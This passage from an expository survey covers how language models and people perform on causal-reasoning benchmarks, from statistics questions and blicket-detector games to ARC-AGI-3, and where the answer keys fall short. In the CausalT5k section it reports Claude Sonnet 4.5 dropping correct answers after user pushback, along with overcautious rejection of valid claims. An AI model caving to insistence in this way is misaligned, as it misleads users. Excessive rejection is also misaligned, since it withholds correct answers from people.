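The model can adjust for a confounder fairly well when told about one, but often doesn't look for one unprompted. Using code nearly doubled its score on the hardest questions, so some of its errors there came from calculating with long tables. Code sometimes lowered the scores of weaker models. Mistral-7B's fell from 14% to 8%, largely because its programs crashed.

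These scores are points from a marking scheme, not percentages of right answers. On the Simpson's paradox questions, a model must mention the confounder, report the effect within each group and explain that the overall figure is misleading to get full marks. A one-line answer with the right conclusion would lose marks on the hardest version, even though the question doesn't ask for any of these details. GPT-4o did the marking, and on 150 answers its marks differed from those of three doctoral students in statistics by an average of 11% of the maximum.

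In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues invented a drink, named it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", and generated data in which it was either good or bad for people's health. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four combinations of name and data. All three models were right in two of the four cases, the same score they would get by ignoring the data.

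Real studies are messier. Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, took 174 questions from 73 published papers, mostly in political science, and three textbooks. One asks whether voting in a local election in November 2007 made people more likely to vote in the primary of January 2008. Comparing voters with non-voters won't do, since people who vote in one election are the kind who vote in the next. But a campaign had sent letters encouraging people to vote to some households, chosen at random. If the letters affected January turnout only by getting people to vote in November, they can serve as what economists call an instrument:

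effect of voting = (rise in January turnout due to letters) / (rise in November turnout due to letters)

Suppose the letters raised November turnout by five percentage points and January turnout by one. Then voting in November made people 20 percentage points (1/5) more likely to vote in January, though this applies only to people who voted in November because of a letter.

Sawarni and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a causal question, a description of the data and the data file, and let it run code. The model had to name the research strategy, the treatment, the outcome, the variables to adjust for and the exact kind of effect, and then estimate the effect. It named the right strategy in 81% of cases but got every part of the design right in only 38%. Sawarni and colleagues conclude that models recognize the broad type of study but often get the details wrong.

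Some of those details are disputable. In 24 of the 33 wrong strategies, the model made the same mistake. It answered that a study of whether home visits by specialists help children's development was a randomized trial. According to the answer key, the data are observational and require adjusting for 25 characteristics of the children and their mothers. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the questions misled the model. But the data come from a real randomized trial, the Infant Health and Development Program, from which a statistician later removed some of the treated children to make the groups unequal. If the model recognized the study, it might well have recalled that it was a trial.

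Another 28 failures involve studies that use a cutoff, for example comparing candidates who barely won an election with candidates who barely lost. The model called the result a "local average treatment effect", while the answer key uses "conditional" instead of "local". Economists often call the effect at a cutoff local, so marking the model wrong here tests vocabulary more than causal reasoning. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that they accept only one answer per question, although several may be defensible.

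The model also made real errors. In 42 cases it left out variables it needed to adjust for. For a study of whether having sisters affects men's views on women's roles, it missed the instrument the original researchers had used, the sex of the next-younger sibling. Its estimates were still better than its designs. In 83% of cases the estimate fell within the range of uncertainty around the reference answer, and in only two of 174 did the model find a clear effect in the opposite direction.

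Zhang and Parra (2026), in *CausalVerify*, also separated the choice of design from its execution. They had nine models analyse data with their own designs, then gave them the reference design and its conventions. The share of runs that reproduced both the estimate and its standard error rose from 15% to 51.5%. Choosing the design was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but almost half of the runs failed even with the reference design. On the two newest problems, only models from the family that had helped build the reference answers benefited, which suggests that the reference design partly reflected how that developer's models tend to analyse data.

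### Stories, traps and arguments

Other benchmarks set causal questions in ordinary prose and leave out the numbers. Li and colleagues wanted to compare the levels of Pearl's ladder fairly, so METER has three questions about each of 4,145 short passages. In an example like theirs, a man comes to hospital with a blocked artery, and his heart muscle dies gradually over the four hours that the blockage goes untreated. What caused the lack of blood to his heart? What will happen if the doctors open the artery? Would less muscle have died if they had found the blockage at the start? Each question has five possible answers. These are the percentages that models and people got right, when the models had no worked examples to follow:

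| | Cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 78 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 93 | 82 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94 | 82 | 73 |
| People | 96 | 93 | 91 |

Unlike Pearl's first level, the first level here tests reading, because the passage already states the cause the model has to find. A model with four billion parameters does about as well as one eight times larger (both score 87%). On counterfactuals, the larger model leads by 18 points.

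GPT-4o's successors got counterfactuals wrong far more often than people did. Gemini 3 Pro's most common mistake, which made up 43% of its errors at this level, was choosing an answer that the passage didn't support. Li and colleagues interpret this as a loss of faithfulness to the text. Another explanation may be that counterfactuals require readers to fill in things the passage leaves out, and the models fill in more than the answer key allows. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and both the right and wrong answers, which people then corrected. The human scores show that the key isn't arbitrary, but they come from five students with training in language processing, who answered a sample of 100 items.

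Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalT5k*, collected 5,147 short cases and tried to find out how models fail as well as how often. Some cases describe a sound study, such as a randomized trial, and others contain a trap. In one trap, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience. The models took different subsets of the cases, and these are the percentages they got right:

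| | Judge a claim (100 cases) | Reject a tempting claim (1,360) | Judge a counterfactual (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95 | 83 | 55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 88 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 96 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | not tested | 56 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never accepted a bad claim in the first column, but it also rejected 40% of the good ones. A model this cautious could score well in the second column without reasoning well, because rejecting the claim is always right there. GPT-5.2's 96% in the second column is impressive only because it also accepted 90% of the good claims in the first.

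The third column is odder, since GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, did better than two models from 2025. It covers counterfactuals, which a model can label valid, invalid or dependent on something unstated. The claim that Portland would have won six basketball championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan belongs in the last group, because the team, the coach and the injuries would all have been different. GPT-5.2 often answered "it depends" when the key had a definite answer. That may be excessive caution, as Geng and colleagues think, or it may be a better answer than the one in the key. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the early cases, which could favour models whose judgments resemble theirs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 98.5%, on the tempting claims.

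Geng and colleagues also tested what happens when a user disagrees. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on 304 intervention cases fell from 97% to 27% after the pushback, while GPT-5.2's fell from 88% to 85%. Someone who understands why the golf-ball claim is wrong shouldn't drop the point because a stranger insists. But Claude found the right answers at first, so this is a failure to stick to them more than a failure of causal reasoning.

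Five somewhat older models failed differently. Their responses identified the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases they identified it and still gave a final answer that didn't reflect it. For example, a response might say "this may be confounded" and then endorse the claim.

Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model's explanation is coherent. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked models 220 open-ended what-if questions from science and the humanities. They turned each answer into a graph of events and mechanisms and checked it for breaks. Fluent answers often had missing links or departed from the question's premise. Because such questions have no single right answer, the method measures whether an answer is coherent, not whether it is true.

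### What the scores measure

The simplest explanation for a low score on a question like the one about glimt is bad arithmetic. Comparing a model's answers to the association and intervention versions can test this. The two versions differ only in the weights, so a model that gets 58% against 72% for the first but can't get 70% against 60% for the second doesn't have a problem with arithmetic. If it gets both wrong, the cause is unclear. Most benchmarks report an overall score for each level, and these scores can't be compared this way because questions on different levels usually use different numbers.

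It is harder to tell a lack of statistical training from a lack of causal understanding. Someone can see why the treatment looks worse than it is without knowing the adjustment formula, which people learn in a course. A fair test would therefore ask both whether the raw comparison can be trusted and what the corrected figures are. A model that can answer only the first question has the causal idea but lacks the technique. If it produces the corrected figures but can't explain why they differ from the raw ones, it has only the technique.

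Programs generated the answers to CLadder and Corr2Cause, so a program can get 100% on either if it receives the questions in symbols. This is a reason for caution about high scores. Jin and colleagues based Corr2Cause on a standard procedure, the PC algorithm, which starts with a line between every pair of variables, removes the lines that the independences rule out, and then works out the arrows. A language model that learned to carry out this procedure reliably would be doing what the benchmark asks, but a program from the 1990s can do the same.

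A language model does have to get from a paragraph of English to the graph, which such a program can't do. In CLadder this step is small because the paragraph lists the arrows, but it grows with the amount that the question leaves out. In the voting study nobody mentions an instrument, and the model has to notice that the letters are one because they went out at random and had no other way to affect turnout in January. Noticing this takes knowledge of letters and elections and an idea of what would make a comparison fair, which no formula provides. If causal understanding shows anywhere, I expect it to show here, but this is also where the answer keys are least certain.

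These benchmarks seem to face a trade-off that better engineering won't remove. A question has a provably correct answer only if it states all the assumptions, and then the model mostly has to calculate. Leaving the assumptions to the model tests its judgment, but experts disagree on such judgments.

Comparisons with people would help, but few exist, partly because the questions are unpleasant to answer. A six-variable item in Corr2Cause has a premise of more than 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), which mostly lists which variables, named by letters, correlate. Few people without training could solve one, and those with training would want to use a computer. Du and colleagues used statisticians to mark the models' answers but report no scores for statisticians taking the test. For the questions from published papers, the answer key is the original researchers' own design, so they score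 100% by definition. It would be more useful to know how often a second economist, given only the question and the data file, chooses the same design.

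## Can machines discover causes by experiment?

Nearly all the benchmarks so far give models evidence that someone else has gathered. Even ReplaySCM, which includes the results of interventions, supplies them as finished tables. Lake and colleagues, like Gopnik, wanted a learner more like a child with a two-lever toy or an adult with a new video game, one that acts to find out what its actions cause.

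### Blicket detectors for machines

Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, turned the on-screen blicket detector for children into a test for learning programs. A program put objects on the detector, saw whether it lit up, and could move on at any point to a quiz about which objects were blickets. It gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. The researchers trained reinforcement learners, which adjust their behaviour to earn more reward, for up to 120,000 rounds each.

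The programs did well on the arrangements they had practised and badly on those the researchers had held back. Kosoy and colleagues concluded that the programs had mostly memorized patterns, but added that they had practised on only a handful of arrangements, perhaps too few to generalize from. Still, preschoolers had run about a dozen tests each on a detector they had never used.

The programs also tended to stop exploring too early. Another program, which learned by imitating recordings of a player making random moves, averaged 0.16 points out of 3. The program averaged 2.37 when the researchers forced the random player to make 15 moves before the quiz.

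The language models of the time did poorly too. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM could not work out the detector's causal structure from descriptions in words, according to a summary in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026). *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that LaMDA, another Google model, largely failed to keep track of the evidence in blicket tasks. It suggested that such learning can't come from language alone and may require exploring the real world.

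By 2025 language models could run the experiments themselves. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models reliably discovered the rule when any one blicket could light the detector, but struggled when it took more than one at once. Lucas and colleagues had found the same imbalance in undergraduates but not in young children.

### Which test to run

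A small example shows how this bias can spoil an experiment. Suppose a detector lights up with objects A, B and C all on it, and either any one blicket is enough to light it, or exactly two of the objects are blickets and the detector needs both. The first rule allows seven sets of blickets (each object alone, each of the three pairs, and all three), and the second allows only the three pairs. We can treat these ten possibilities as equally likely.

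A test is useful if it rules out many possibilities whichever way it turns out. The usual measure is in bits:

information gained = log₂(possibilities before ÷ possibilities after)

A test that is certain to halve the list gains one bit.

| First test | Possibilities in which the detector lights | Average information |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4 of 10 | 0.97 bits |
| A and B | 7 of 10 | 0.88 bits |
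| A, B and C again | 10 of 10 | 0 bits |

So the learner should start with a single object, say A. If the detector lights, one blicket is enough to activate it, and testing B and C separately will show whether each of them is a blicket.

If the detector stays dark, six possibilities remain. Trying B alone would split them into groups of two and four, but trying A and B together splits them evenly. The best next test therefore includes A again, even though A alone did not light the detector. A learner who tests this way needs 3.4 tests on average, the fewest of any strategy.

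Someone who assumes that one blicket is enough to light the detector will rule out A and try B. If B fails too, they will conclude that C must be the blicket, since something lit the detector at the start. But C alone is only one of four remaining possibilities, because the detector might instead need one of the three pairs.

### Adults and models choosing their own tests

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared the two kinds of learner directly. Gopnik is one of the authors. They recruited 306 adults for an online game with four objects and a "nexiom machine", a name they invented so that knowledge of blickets would not help. A third of the adults chose their own tests and stopped when they liked. Then they had to say which objects were nexioms and whether the machine needed any one of them or all of them. Six language models played the same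 game 24 times with each rule. These are the percentages that got both the objects and the rule exactly right:

| | Any one works | All needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 42 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 100 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 75 | 25 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 46 | 4 |

Every learner found the all-needed rule harder, but GPT-5 solved it in 22 of 24 attempts, compared with 34 of 51 adults. Samiei and colleagues instead emphasize that strong models generally remained below the top human explorers. They defined this group as people with perfect scores, six for each rule, so no model could have beaten it.

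GPT-5 also wasted no more tests than most people. It averaged 10.4 tests when it solved the harder rule, compared with 11.2 for the adults who solved it and 8.5 for the six chosen adults. Four objects allow only 15 combinations, so neither GPT-5 nor the people were very efficient.

Results from the other two groups of adults show that it matters who runs the experiment. One group watched tests that another participant had chosen. With the all-needed rule, 45% of them picked out exactly the right objects, compared with 69% of those who chose their own tests. The third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% picked out the right objects. The undergraduates in the earlier study had only watched, which may partly explain why they did poorly compared with preschoolers.

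GPT-5 has almost certainly read about blicket experiments, and giving the machine a new name doesn't hide what kind of puzzle it is. A learner who already knows that some machines need two objects at once has less to discover. But GPT-5 could not have read which of the four objects would work this time, so it did find the causes by experiment, though it probably already knew the possible rules.

### Looking for evidence against a guess

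In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The participants proposed other triples, heard whether each one fitted, and announced the rule when they thought they knew it. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might try 10, 12, 14 and then 1, 3, 5, hear "yes" both times, and feel sure. Trying 1, 2, 10 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

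Only six people got the rule right the first time. On average, they had run 1.8 tests that went against their guess for every test that agreed with it. Those whose first answer was wrong had run about one test that went against their guess for every four that agreed with it.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven language models a similar game with a variety of rules and up to 45 turns. All of them mostly proposed triples that fit their current guess, and those that did so less often tended to find more rules. Success rates ranged from 6% for a small model that answered without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

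Advice that psychologists devised for people also helped some models. One version tells the player to take a property of the last triple and try its opposite. Another asks for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. With this advice, the six models that reasoned before answering averaged 56%, up from 42%. Models that answered directly gained little, and asking for two rules made two of these models much worse.

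The "try the opposite" advice also helped in the blicket game, where it raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B, a downloadable model, from 57% to 86% when the model could reason first. Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models on records of the models' own play under this advice, and the trained models did better at the game without it. One small model also became better at correcting its mistakes in competition mathematics, and solved 60% of one set of problems instead of 33%.

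A test that agrees with a guess can still be useful. If the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, agreeing tests are the ones that reveal the error, and Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that their rules were mostly broad. Looking for counterevidence is also only one part of the skill. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success on the number game rose from 33% to 41%, although its ratio of contrary to agreeing tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

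### When the rule changes

In the case with three objects, the learner knew all ten possibilities from the start. Experimenters can also find that the right answer was not among the possibilities they started with. Alderete and colleagues, at the company Amigo AI, built a blicket task around this situation. They needed a harder task because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the ordinary one every time when it knew the two candidate rules.

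In their version, A and B together light the detector until they have done so a set number of times. Then, without warning, the detector needs C, D and E instead. The researchers compared three agents over 50 runs each:

- Claude with only a description of the task.
- Claude with a four-step procedure: test objects singly, test combinations, review the evidence, verify.
- Claude with the procedure and a monitor, a smaller model that watched for signs of trouble, such as a rule that had stopped working, and then added a step for investigating it.

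Among runs in which the agent lit the detector again after the rule changed, Claude alone found the new rule 73% of the time, and Claude with the procedure found it 94% of the time. Adding the monitor made no real difference to that figure. But without the monitor, the agent using the procedure answered just after the rule had changed, before testing anything again, in 28% of runs. With the monitor, this happened in 6%. Across all runs, Claude alone was right 70% of the time, Claude with the procedure 68%, and Claude with both the procedure and the monitor 90%.

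Alderete and colleagues describe this as the agent enlarging its own space of hypotheses. That seems generous, since the designers wrote the monitor's list of possible surprises and included a changed rule. The researchers concede that their agents choose among hypotheses prepared in advance and don't come up with new ones. The list also included the possibility that the order of the objects mattered, yet when it did, the full agent was right only 30% of the time and Claude alone 20%. When the detector worked only 70% of the time, the scaffolds didn't help at all. Where a learner's hypotheses come from is as open a question for these agents as it is for children.

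### A failing greenhouse

Blicket detector experiments involve a few objects and give clear answers. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that looks more like real troubleshooting. In its main part, a production system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has begun to perform worse, and the agent has to find out why and recommend a fix. The agent has about 25 controls to adjust and 26 readings to take, and it can run 15 experiments, each on 400 units.

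A hidden causal model determines every result. The names are realistic, but the researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so textbook knowledge is a poor guide. Each system also contains one of nine traps. In one, the raw correlation points the wrong way, as in the treatment table. In another, a control improves the reported figure without improving what that figure is supposed to measure. A fix counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement of the best available fix. To pass, the agent must also explain the cause correctly.

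GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Because the simulator can grade every experiment as if it were the final answer, the researchers could see where each investigation stopped. These percentages come from the first run of each model:

| | Tested a real cause by itself | Changed it in the right direction | Tried a fix that worked | Also explained the cause |
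|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 |
| Average of 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 11 |

Astra usually identified the right control but failed to find the right dose or the second control the fix needed. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to test the right control separately. Agents that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so they rarely failed at drawing the conclusion. No model scored above 6% on systems with two independent causes, or on systems where a treatment helped one group and harmed another.

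Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is surprising because, with its best set-up, it got 90% of the main questions right on the other part of *ACED*, where the agent is told what to compare and only has to collect and interpret the data. Evidently, an agent that can answer a causal question can't always work out which question to ask.

The best reason not to read too much into the top scores is that a simple script found a working fix for about 51% of the systems, against 53% for Astra. The script ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests the most promising ones. It can't explain its fixes well, and it fails when there are two causes. But it shows that correlation followed by trial and error is enough to fix about half of the systems.

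Some of the models' failures may have little to do with causal reasoning. An agent in this benchmark sees only its latest result and its own notes from the previous turn, though it can run code on the stored data. When the researchers let Astra see the whole conversation, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%. Chance also affects the scores, as GPT-6.1 Sol's pass rate varied between 22% and 43% over three runs on the same systems. The researchers caution that they can't tell from their records whether a failure came from weak causal reasoning, weak statistics or weak search.

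### What became of the Frostbite Challenge

Lake and colleagues had proposed the Atari game Frostbite as a test of learning by acting, because a neural network still played it badly after hundreds of hours, while two people learned it in minutes. Researchers then worked on reducing the amount of practice needed. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, from 2019, limited its program to 100,000 actions per game, about two hours of play, and this became a standard limit. The program learned to predict the next screens from the current ones and the player's action, then practised in a simulation made from those predictions. Unlike DQN, it therefore learned what each action does to the screen.

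Two years later EfficientZero, a program by Weirui Ye and colleagues, had a median score above human level across 26 Atari games after two hours of play. On Frostbite it scored a few hundred points, less than a tenth of the professional's score. In 2023 a program called BBF reached human level on a similar average with the same amount of practice, although it doesn't plan with a model of the game. Learning a game as quickly as people do is therefore weak evidence that a system has a causal model of it.

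In 2021 Pedro Tsividis took a different approach, working with Tenenbaum and Gershman, who had helped set the challenge, and others. Their Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent (EMPA) assumes that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that some of them pursue goals, and that specific things happen when objects touch. It writes its theory of a game as a short program that a game engine can run. It uses Bayes's rule to find programs that fit what it has seen, tries out interactions it is unsure about, and plans by running the program forward. On 90 Atari-style games it learned about as efficiently as people.

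EMPA comes closest to directly demonstrating the 2016 argument, and it shows that explicit causal models are enough for fast learning in such games. It provides less evidence about whether they are necessary. The researchers wrote the games themselves, in a description language for simple video games, and built much knowledge about such games into the agent. Critics doubted that the method would work on the real Atari games, where searching for a program that fits would take far too long.

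### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is effectively the current version of the challenge, though it has a different name. François Chollet, an AI researcher, began the ARC series in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells, most of which the foundation keeps private. The player gets no instructions or goal. It can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell, and must find out by trial and error what these actions do and what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures.

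Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this threshold, so it does not mean that most people can solve every game.

The score depends on the number of actions. For each level, it compares the AI's count with that of a typical person among those who completed the level:

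level score = (person's actions ÷ AI's actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If the AI needs 100, it scores 1%, so blindly trying everything earns almost nothing. Later levels count for more, and the score on each level is capped slightly above human performance.

At release in March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these later scores:

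| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.8% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The jump in scores between July and September is partly due to a change in the test set-up. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Another set-up lets it keep its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the other. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, the widely quoted comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8% uses a different set-up for each model.

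Which set-up is fairer depends on the question, but the more generous one seems closer to how the human testers played, since people can remember their earlier moves. In that set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The run cost about $340 per game, while a human tester received about $13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for finishing.

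Memory was one obstacle for earlier models, but a large part of their failure probably came from reading the grid and not from working out the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official games at release, cleared every level of all five text versions. This evidence is limited because the public games are easier than the private ones. The copies also weren't exact, since some of the puzzles are inherently spatial.

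### Is there a causal model inside?

Astra could not have won these games so efficiently without finding out what its actions do. Apart from the easy opening levels, the foundation accepted a level only if random play would solve it less than once in 10,000 tries. Astra's notes also look like a causal model. They record where objects are, which control moves which part, and what has to happen in what order.

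In a further experiment that allowed code, Astra wrote programs that simulated the games. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for route-finding, combat and patrol movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened. This is much like EMPA's method, except that nobody had built it into Astra. The result supports Lake and colleagues' view that explicit models are a good way to learn a new game, and also their critics' view that a general network can learn to build such models by itself.

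However, the games leave out much of what makes causes hard to find. They are deterministic, and nothing changes unless the player acts, so a player who presses a key and sees a door open has no hidden confounder to consider. The difference between seeing and doing, on which Pearl's argument rests, hardly arises. It is more important in *ACED*, where correlations mislead and results vary, and the same model passed less than half the time.

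Practice may also explain some of the scores. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs that an earlier model, Gemini 3, had absorbed material from the previous ARC tests, and warns that developers can generate millions of similar puzzles to train on. No such evidence has come out for the new games, but if a model had practised on thousands of similar ones, its score would overstate how well it learns from scratch.

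ARC-AGI-3 scores only winning. The list of new goals that Lake and colleagues drew up for Frostbite suggests a better test. An examiner could let a system learn a newly written game and then, with no more practice, ask for three things:

- Reach a new goal, such as finishing with exactly two keys left.
- Win after one announced change to the rules, such as guards that now walk backwards.
- Say what would have happened in a game already played if move 12 had been different.

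The examiner can check the last answer by replaying the game with that one move changed. People should take the same tests. A system that matched them on all three would have a causal model of the game in every sense that matters for playing it, whatever the model's internal form. A system that won in fewer moves than people but failed these tests would have learned to win without learning how the game works.

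To settle whether machines can discover causes outside games, tests would need to include hidden confounders and chance, as *ACED* does, and systems with more than one cause. As of late 2026, no model reliably discovers causes under these conditions.

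## Human errors in causal judgment and what they mean for the standard

People are not reliable at finding causes either. In Samiei and colleagues' game, a third of the adults who chose their own tests failed to work out a machine that needed several objects at once. How well people reason about causes matters if they are the model for machine intelligence.

Livesey, Goldwater and Colagiuri, three psychologists at the University of Sydney, raised this objection to Lake and colleagues in *Will human-like machines make human-like mistakes?* (2017). They agreed with Lake and colleagues' central argument but warned that people's causal models are often wrong and resist correction, and that people apply them to situations they don't fit. They called these faults pervasive and advised caution in building machines with similar capacities. Their citations include research on mistrust of vaccines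 and belief in alternative medicine.

Lake and colleagues' reply to their commentators concentrated on other disagreements. They didn't strictly need to answer this objection to defend their original argument, because a causal model can be false. A man who thinks last year's flu shot gave him the flu has a causal model, and he uses it to predict what will happen if he skips the shot this year. But an examiner who tests for causal reasoning has to decide which answers are right, and the usual human answer is sometimes wrong.

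### Two causes of one effect

Psychologists have studied this gap closely for colliders, such as grass that either rain or a sprinkler can wet. Suppose it rains on half of all nights, and the sprinkler runs on half of them, on a timer that takes no account of the weather. Either one always wets the grass, and nothing else does. Four kinds of night are then equally likely:

| | Sprinkler ran | Sprinkler off |
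|---|---|---|
| Rain | Wet | Wet |
| No rain | Wet | Dry |

If the grass is wet in the morning, there are three equally likely explanations: rain alone, the sprinkler alone, or both. Two of them include rain, so the probability of rain is 2/3. If you then learn that the sprinkler ran, two explanations remain and the probability of rain falls to 1/2, the same as before you looked at the grass. If you learn instead that the sprinkler was off, it must have rained.

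The fall from 2/3 to 1/2 is called explaining away, because the sprinkler fully accounts for the wet grass. Researchers often measure it as the difference between the last two answers, here 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points. A learner that only tracks which things go together is likely to get this wrong. Rain and sprinklers both go with wet grass, so evidence of one can look like evidence of the other.

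Before you see the grass, learning whether the sprinkler ran should not change your estimate of the probability of rain. This follows from the causal Markov condition, which says that once you know a variable's direct causes, only learning about its effects can change its probability. Someone who thinks rain is more likely after hearing that the sprinkler ran, without having seen the grass, commits a *Markov violation*.

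### Eleven questions for 48 students

Rehder and Waldmann tested both patterns in *Failures of explaining away and screening off* (2017). In the part that later researchers used for comparison with machines, 48 students at New York University read about a collider in economics, the weather or sociology. In one sociology story, high urbanization causes high socio-economic mobility because cities offer opportunities, and low interest in religion also causes high mobility because it leaves greed unrestrained. Other students read that high urbanization causes *low* mobility. The study varied the directions in this way to guard against students answering from what they already believed about cities.

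After a test on the story, each student made 11 judgments by moving a slider between 0 and 100, with a diagram of the causes still on the screen.

| Judgments | Question | Sound answers | The students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | How likely is the effect with no cause, one cause or both? | Higher with each cause | Higher with each cause |
| 2 | How likely is one cause if the other is present, or absent? | The same both times | Higher if the other is present |
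| 3 | The effect is present. How likely is one cause if the other is present, unknown or absent? | Lowest if the other is present, highest if it is absent | In the right order, but only about nine points apart |
| 3 | The effect is absent. How likely is one cause, in the same three cases? | Low, and much the same each time | Lower than before, but often near the middle of the scale |

Rehder and Waldmann call the underlying bias "rich get richer", meaning that people think something is more likely to be present when more of the things related to it are present. The bias produces a Markov violation in the second row and nearly cancels explaining away in the third.

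The students got the direction of every causal effect right, so they weren't relying on association alone. They seem to have combined causal reasoning with a tendency to expect things to come in groups. They had learned the system only from a description. Rehder and Waldmann compared learning from descriptions with learning from sample cases, but the comparisons with machines leave out the people who learned from cases.

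### The same questions for four language models

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) later gave the same 11 tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro. Each prompt contained a whole story and one question.

The stories give no probabilities, so no single number is the right answer to any question. Dettki and colleagues therefore measured how closely a model's answers, ranked from lowest to highest, matched the order of the students' answers. They also tested whether all of a student's or model's answers could come from the same causal model. To do this, they took a network with two causes and one effect, searched for the base rates and causal strengths that best reproduced the answers, and calculated the correlation between the network's answers and the real ones.

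| | Agreement with students | Fit to a causal network | Explained away? | Kept the causes independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | | 0.78 | Weakly | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | 0.89 | More than students | Nearly |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.88 | Most strongly | Not quite |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | No | Worse than students |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | 0.67 | No | Worse than students |

The two models that agreed best with people were also more consistent than people. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, even when the effect was known, as a purely associative learner would. GPT-4o erred slightly in the opposite direction and treated one cause as mild evidence against the other when the effect was unknown.

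The models also relied more than the students on what they knew about the subject. For the average student, the fitted strengths of the two causes differed by only 0.12, on a scale from −3 to 3, while for each model they differed by at least 0.45. The students apparently treated "urbanization" and "religion" as little more than labels. Prior knowledge of these subjects is useful in sociology, but it interferes with a test of reasoning from stated premises.

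Differences in method may account for some of the results. The students' slider started at 50, and Dettki and colleagues suspect that it drew answers towards the middle. The students' average answers spanned 66 points of the scale, while every model's spanned at least 78. A pull towards 50 would shrink every difference between the students' answers, including their explaining away. It couldn't explain their Markov violations, because it wouldn't create a difference between answers that would otherwise be equal.

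### More than twenty models

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 models. Most explained away more strongly than the students, and most treated the two causes as independent. In a workshop paper on the same tasks, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki (2025) found that 27 of 30 models explained away, 24 of them more strongly than people. Eight models committed Markov violations when they had to answer immediately. OpenAI's o3 committed none and explained away perfectly.

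The models' agreement with the students rose to a correlation of about 0.85 and then levelled off. The correlation can be this high even if the models explain away strongly and the students do so weakly, because it compares only the order of the answers. If the students answered 55, 60 and 64 to three questions and a model answered 50, 67 and 100, the correlation would be perfect.

Dettki and colleagues then altered the prompts to see whether the models' good answers depended on familiar material. They replaced the variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", and they added irrelevant text, either filler in mock Latin or sentences from a different story. They tested every combination of these changes, with and without a chain of thought, for eight versions in all.

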